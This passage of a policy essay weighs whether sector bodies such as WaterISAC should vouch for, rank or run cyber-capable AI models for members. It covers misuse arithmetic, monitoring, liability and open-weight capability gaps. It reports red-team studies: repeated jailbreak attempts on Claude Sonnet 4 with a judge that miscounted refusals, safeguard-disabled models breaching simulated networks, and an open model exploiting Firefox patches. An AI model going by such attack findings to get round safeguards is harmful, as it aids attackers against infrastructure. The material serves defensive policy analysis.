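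Purpose is harder to verify. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code." The user may want to repair the code or find a way into someone else's system. The applicant's job title doesn't settle this, because a security consultant could ask for either reason.

A sector body could confirm which systems a member owns, which is much easier than judging an applicant's intentions. If WaterISAC gave the developer a list of a utility's internet addresses and control equipment, the developer could block attempts to attack anything else. The list would go out of date, and it wouldn't help with software that thousands of organizations run.

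### Ranking applicants

Developers rank applicants because computing power and staff time are limited. A sector's information-sharing center probably has better information than the developer for ranking applicants within that sector, but almost none for ranking them across sectors. Nobody at WaterISAC can say whether a hospital in Ohio should come before a reservoir in Texas, so only a developer or a government can make that comparison.

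Ranking also creates the worst conflicts of interest. A center depends on member fees, and its largest members pay the most and often supply the people on its committees. Suppose 60 firms apply for 20 places, and ten of them employ someone on the committee. Even an honest committee will more easily see why the firms it knows matter. Members could recuse themselves when their own firms come up, but with ten such firms, recusals would interrupt much of the meeting.

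Support from developers creates another conflict of interest. If a center relies on one company's free credits and training, as small members increasingly might, its staff will be reluctant to tell members that a rival's model is better or that the program isn't working. A lottery among applicants that meet a published standard would avoid most of these problems.

### Watching use, and some arithmetic

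If each admitted organization independently has a 0.1 percent chance per year of misusing the model or letting an intruder use its account, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 14 percent with 150 members and 86 percent with 2,000. With 18,000 members, about as many as MS-ISAC had when membership was free, at least one case is practically certain.

These figures count cases of misuse but don't measure how bad each one is, so they make broad access look hopeless. Suppose a misused account finds three exploitable flaws a day in other people's systems until somebody closes the account. The table gives the expected number of flaws found per year when misuse lasts 180 days and when it lasts two.

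| Organizations | Expected cases per year | Flaws found if misuse lasts 180 days | Flaws found if misuse lasts 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.15 | 81 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1,080 | 12 |
| 18,000 | 18 | 9,720 | 108 |

If accounts are closed within two days, giving access to 18,000 organizations is only slightly more dangerous than giving it to 150 that nobody monitors. More careful vetting that cuts the 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent only halves the numbers. All of these inputs are invented, but detection speed matters more than vetting across a wide range of values.

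It fails if the intruder can take everything on the first day, so a developer should cap how much a new account can do. The 0.1 percent isn't fixed either, because, as Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out, limiting a model to a few defenders makes those defenders attractive targets. The cases also aren't independent when hundreds of small utilities rely on the same IT contractor, since one stolen password could open all their accounts.

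The developer has nearly all the means of detecting abuse. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes software that flags possible abuse as it happens, followed by checks of suspicious activity against threat intelligence. FS-ISAC could not do anything comparable because it has no right to audit its members.

A center could still help with false alarms. Suppose the developer's software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest accounts each day. With 18,000 members, that is 18 false alarms a day, or about 6,600 a year, against 18 real cases. If the developer suspended every flagged account, most of those suspended would be innocent. A center could instead call the member and ask whether it is testing its own pumps. Two people could handle the calls at half an hour each, but they would have to call someone other than the account holder, who might be the culprit.

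Software that judges conversations does make mistakes of this sort. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used a group of small models to try 225 times to get harmful answers out of Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge scored 90 of the attempts as successes. One of the researchers read those 90 answers and found no usable harmful instructions in any of them. The judge had often counted a well-organized refusal as cooperation. Only one person checked the answers, and the models are now old, but three other automated graders using a stricter rubric rated far fewer of Claude's answers harmful, between 2 and 12 percent.

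### Why members would hide misuse

Monitoring misses whatever happens outside the developer's computers, such as a contractor copying a list of flaws onto a memory stick. The developer depends on members to report such incidents, and a member that reports one could lose its access.

The utility with the stolen login would report it only if doing so raised its risk of losing access by no more than 4 percentage points. Monitoring helps because it makes silence risky too. If the developer discovers a fraction $q$ of hidden cases and cancels those accounts, the utility will accept a risk $a$ of losing access by reporting as long as

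$$a \le q + 0.04$$

If the developer discovers half of all cases, the utility will accept a risk of up to 54 percent. Good monitoring therefore leads members to report more, besides catching misuse directly.

The other remedy is to lower $a$ by promising that members who report an accident promptly will keep their access. American aviation has a similar arrangement, in which pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoid the penalty. The reports go to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules. A sector center could likewise collect reports of lost logins and careless handling, and pass on only what the developer needs to limit the damage. This wouldn't work for a firm that misused the model on purpose, since reporting the misuse would also mean confessing to a crime.

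The center and the developer have reasons to keep quiet too. A center that vouched for a firm is embarrassed if the firm turns out to be a front. A developer that discloses misuse may frighten customers and, after June 2026, may fear that the government will take its model offline. Riegler and colleagues note that one of the government's conditions for lifting its restrictions on Anthropic's models was that the company report malicious activity. A sector center can't impose that duty on a developer.

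### Suspending users

Only the developer can cut off a hosted account within minutes, and it can also take milder steps. OpenAI lists extra blocking, lower usage limits, repeat identity checks, moving users to a lower tier and removing them. A center can expel a member, but that alone does not disable the member's account. The center would help most by telling the developer when a firm has closed, changed owners or dismissed the employee who held the login.

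Governments can suspend everyone's access to a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's best models in June, without warning and with no remedy in their contracts. No sector center could have prevented that. A center that ran one of these models for its members would have lost access too, so it would need a second model ready.

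### Harm, antitrust and appeals

If a firm attacks someone with a model it got on a center's recommendation, the victim may sue the center. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that share threat data, but recommending a customer isn't sharing threat data. Suppose a center vouches for 2,000 members, two of them misuse a model each year, and one case in ten leads to a successful $5 million claim against the center. The expected cost is $1 million a year, or $500 per member, which is four times what WaterISAC charges its smallest utilities. A center could reduce this cost by vouching only for an applicant's identity, and a careful lawyer would probably insist on that limit.

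Antitrust risk also depends on how much the center decides. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that companies exaggerate this risk, citing the antitrust agencies' assurances about sharing threat information. Those assurances cover sharing warnings, but they don't cover a committee that refuses a rival access to a model. The Comcast employees note that even a developer deciding alone who gets access can give some companies in a sector an advantage over others. A center would face the least antitrust risk if it only confirmed facts, and did so on equal terms for anyone who asked.

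Refused applicants need a reason and a reviewer who didn't make the original decision. A center would be a poor reviewer of its own refusals. If it only vouched for members and someone else made the decisions, it could take a member's side in an appeal. It might also notice patterns that a single applicant can't, such as eight rural utilities all failing the same question about security staff.

### Three roles, three members

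The differences between vouching, running the model and deciding are clearest in three example members: a water utility with two employees, a bank with hundreds of security staff, and a real consulting firm where one employee secretly sells access to criminals.

| Role of the body | Small water utility | Large bank | Rogue consulting firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching | Passes the identity check but may never use the model | Gains little, as developers already know it | Passes, because the firm is real |
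| Running the model | Gets findings without needing an analyst | Probably won't hand over its flaws | Never touches the model but may request a scan of somebody else's network |
| Deciding | Competes with larger members for places | May help to rank its own rivals | Loses access only if the developer shares evidence |

The body should run the model for the utility. Booz Allen's analyst needed a day and a half per system with Mythos. At that pace, three analysts could review one system a year for each of the roughly 430 utilities that were WaterISAC members in 2024, and about 310 analysts could do the same for all 45,000 of the country's smaller water systems. These staffing estimates are probably low, since Booz Allen's staff are skilled and an analyst examining an old pump controller has to avoid stopping the pump.

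The usual worry is that a body running the model would collect every member's weaknesses in one place. This is riskier than leaving the lists with members only because thieves would try harder to rob the center and because the loss would come all at once. If 430 utilities each keep a list of 30 flaws, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of having it stolen, the expected loss is 129 flaws a year. A center that holds all 12,900 flaws and has the same 1 percent chance of theft has the same expected loss. The center therefore needs to be a good deal more secure than its members, which isn't hard when they have no security staff, and it should delete each list once the repairs are done.

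The bank wouldn't want this service because it can run the model itself, and JPMorganChase was in Glasswing from the start. It would also be reluctant to store details of its unpatched flaws with a body whose committees include its competitors.

The rogue firm best shows the limits of vouching, because the center can truthfully confirm that the firm exists, has real customers and employs the applicant, and the developer will still let in a criminal. There is a market for this kind of access. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had found attackers using "illegal API resellers," who sell unauthorized use of hosted models. It is safer for the center to run the model on the firm's behalf, provided it checks that the firm owns what it wants scanned. But any of the center's own employees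 could then do what the consultant did, with access to far more.

A sector body could take different roles for different members, vouching for the few that can use a model themselves and running one for the rest. MS-ISAC's pilot with OpenAI falls between these two roles, because small public bodies use the model themselves but get training and help.

### Firms that belong to nothing

If developers admitted only members of sector bodies, they would exclude most of the organizations they want to reach. Well over 90% of American water systems, for example, don't belong to WaterISAC. A membership rule would also force organizations to pay a sector body's fee to get access, and give that body power over firms that never agreed to its rules. Many places outside the United States have no comparable body. In June, Chatham House noted that most governments, central banks and organizations were outside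 the early programs.

The center could vouch for nonmembers for a small fee, but it would know much less about them. A national rural association, a state government or an equipment supplier might know more. OpenAI's plan names several types of intermediary for small organizations, including companies that manage other firms' security, sector organizations, security vendors and CISA-supported programs. Using several makes it less likely that one center's weak coverage or bad judgment shuts a town out, but it also lets a dishonest applicant look for the laxest one.

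The Internet Governance Project would go further. It opposes central gatekeeping, thinks Glasswing's "club governance" has to evolve, and wants developers to give advanced tools directly to operators, because operators have every reason to protect their own networks. A telephone company has the staff to act on that incentive, but a two-person utility does not.

### Open-weight models

Access control by a center matters little if attackers can download an equally good model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or take the model back, and anyone with some skill can remove the safeguards.

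Open-weight models are close behind closed ones on cyber tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models were also much cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured the newer GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI and found a gap of six to seven months. That October result places GLM-5.3 near the level of the best closed models of March or April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The gap in general ability may be even shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*,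 put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3.

Attackers already use such models. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributed largely to free hacking software combined with cheap open models or resold access. After a run of critical vulnerabilities in October, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, asked whether he had underrated the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). But he also saw the strain on incident responders as a sign that more people were working to patch the internet.

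The reply is that a six-month head start is worth having, and that averages hide a large difference at the top. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July. Given 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 never took full control, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the best closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got those results, but the comparison shows what a rogue user with the fullest access might do. US government testers at CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

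Closed models have since become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, with their safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. Keeping criminals away from the fullest version of GPT-6.2 Astra therefore still denies them capabilities they can't get from a model they can download.

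How much defenders gain from a six-month lead depends on how they spend it. Suppose an open model catches up after 195 days. A utility that takes 60 days to get access and 90 to repair what it finds has 45 days to spare. If joining the body that vouches for it took seven months, as FIRST's admission process does, attackers would have an equivalent model before the utility had access. So a sector body is useful for vouching mainly for organizations it has already checked.

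The software makers may have used their time well. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that in September the makers were issuing patches at record rates and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. The article also covered a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. When attacks did rise that autumn, the NCSC found that they exploited familiar weaknesses. This fits a pattern in which early access helped software companies while attackers targeted organizations that hadn't installed the updates, though the timing alone can't prove it.

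A published fix can even help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox browser, so fixes are often visible before users receive them. Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. No gatekeeper could have stopped that, since both the model and the fixes were public. Shipping updates faster would help, and so would a sector body that got its members to install them the same day.

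### The system around the model

Riegler and colleagues think the debate about who gets which model is too narrow. A model attacks or defends as part of a system, which includes the software that feeds it code, runs its suggestions and checks the results, known as a harness or scaffold.

The researchers wrote a small program with nine deliberate flaws and gave it to a very small open-weight model that runs on an ordinary laptop. The system found all nine when the model ran inside a full harness, which included a search for suspicious patterns, a set of hand-made test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts, the model on its own pointed to two of the flawed lines and couldn't trigger any of the flaws, so nearly all the ability had come from conventional software.

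The test covered about 550 lines of code, and the researchers had improved the harness over five versions against the same nine flaws, so the perfect score means little. They also didn't try a larger model, which might have managed without the help. They describe better evidence from another project, AgentFlow. With the model held fixed, the model's score on 89 computer tasks ranged from about 20 to 80 percent depending on the harness. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten unknown flaws in a real web browser, running 192 specialized chips for a week.

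Riegler and colleagues accept that restricting models buys time and is necessary against attackers who will ignore any rule, but they consider it insufficient because serious criminal groups and state agencies can build harnesses. They concede that most attackers can't, and that losing the best model is a real obstacle for those attackers. But they argue that policy is mainly aimed at the capable ones, and that a harness becomes available to everyone once somebody publishes it.

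Their argument implies that gatekeepers should ask what a model adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses this test. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a similar harness, within a reasonable time and without extra expert help. A center could apply the same test to its members' requests and send those that score zero to an ordinary model, with no special vetting.

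It also changes who should answer for a system's abilities. Riegler and colleagues want whoever builds the harness to assess what the whole system can do, since the builder controls it and can foresee the results. They argue that EU law has no clear category for this role. A sector body that ran a model for its members would be building a harness, so it would take on this duty. AI developers can test their models before release, but they can't anticipate what WaterISAC's engineers might attach to them.

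For small members, a good harness may matter more than the best model. A water center could build one for the few dozen pump controllers its members use and pair it with a cheap open-weight model, without ever needing a developer's approval. But a harness that reliably finds flaws in pump controllers would be just as useful to somebody who wants to stop the pumps. If the center gave copies to its members, it would have to decide whom to trust, as a developer does, but without a developer's logs or any way to switch the copies off.
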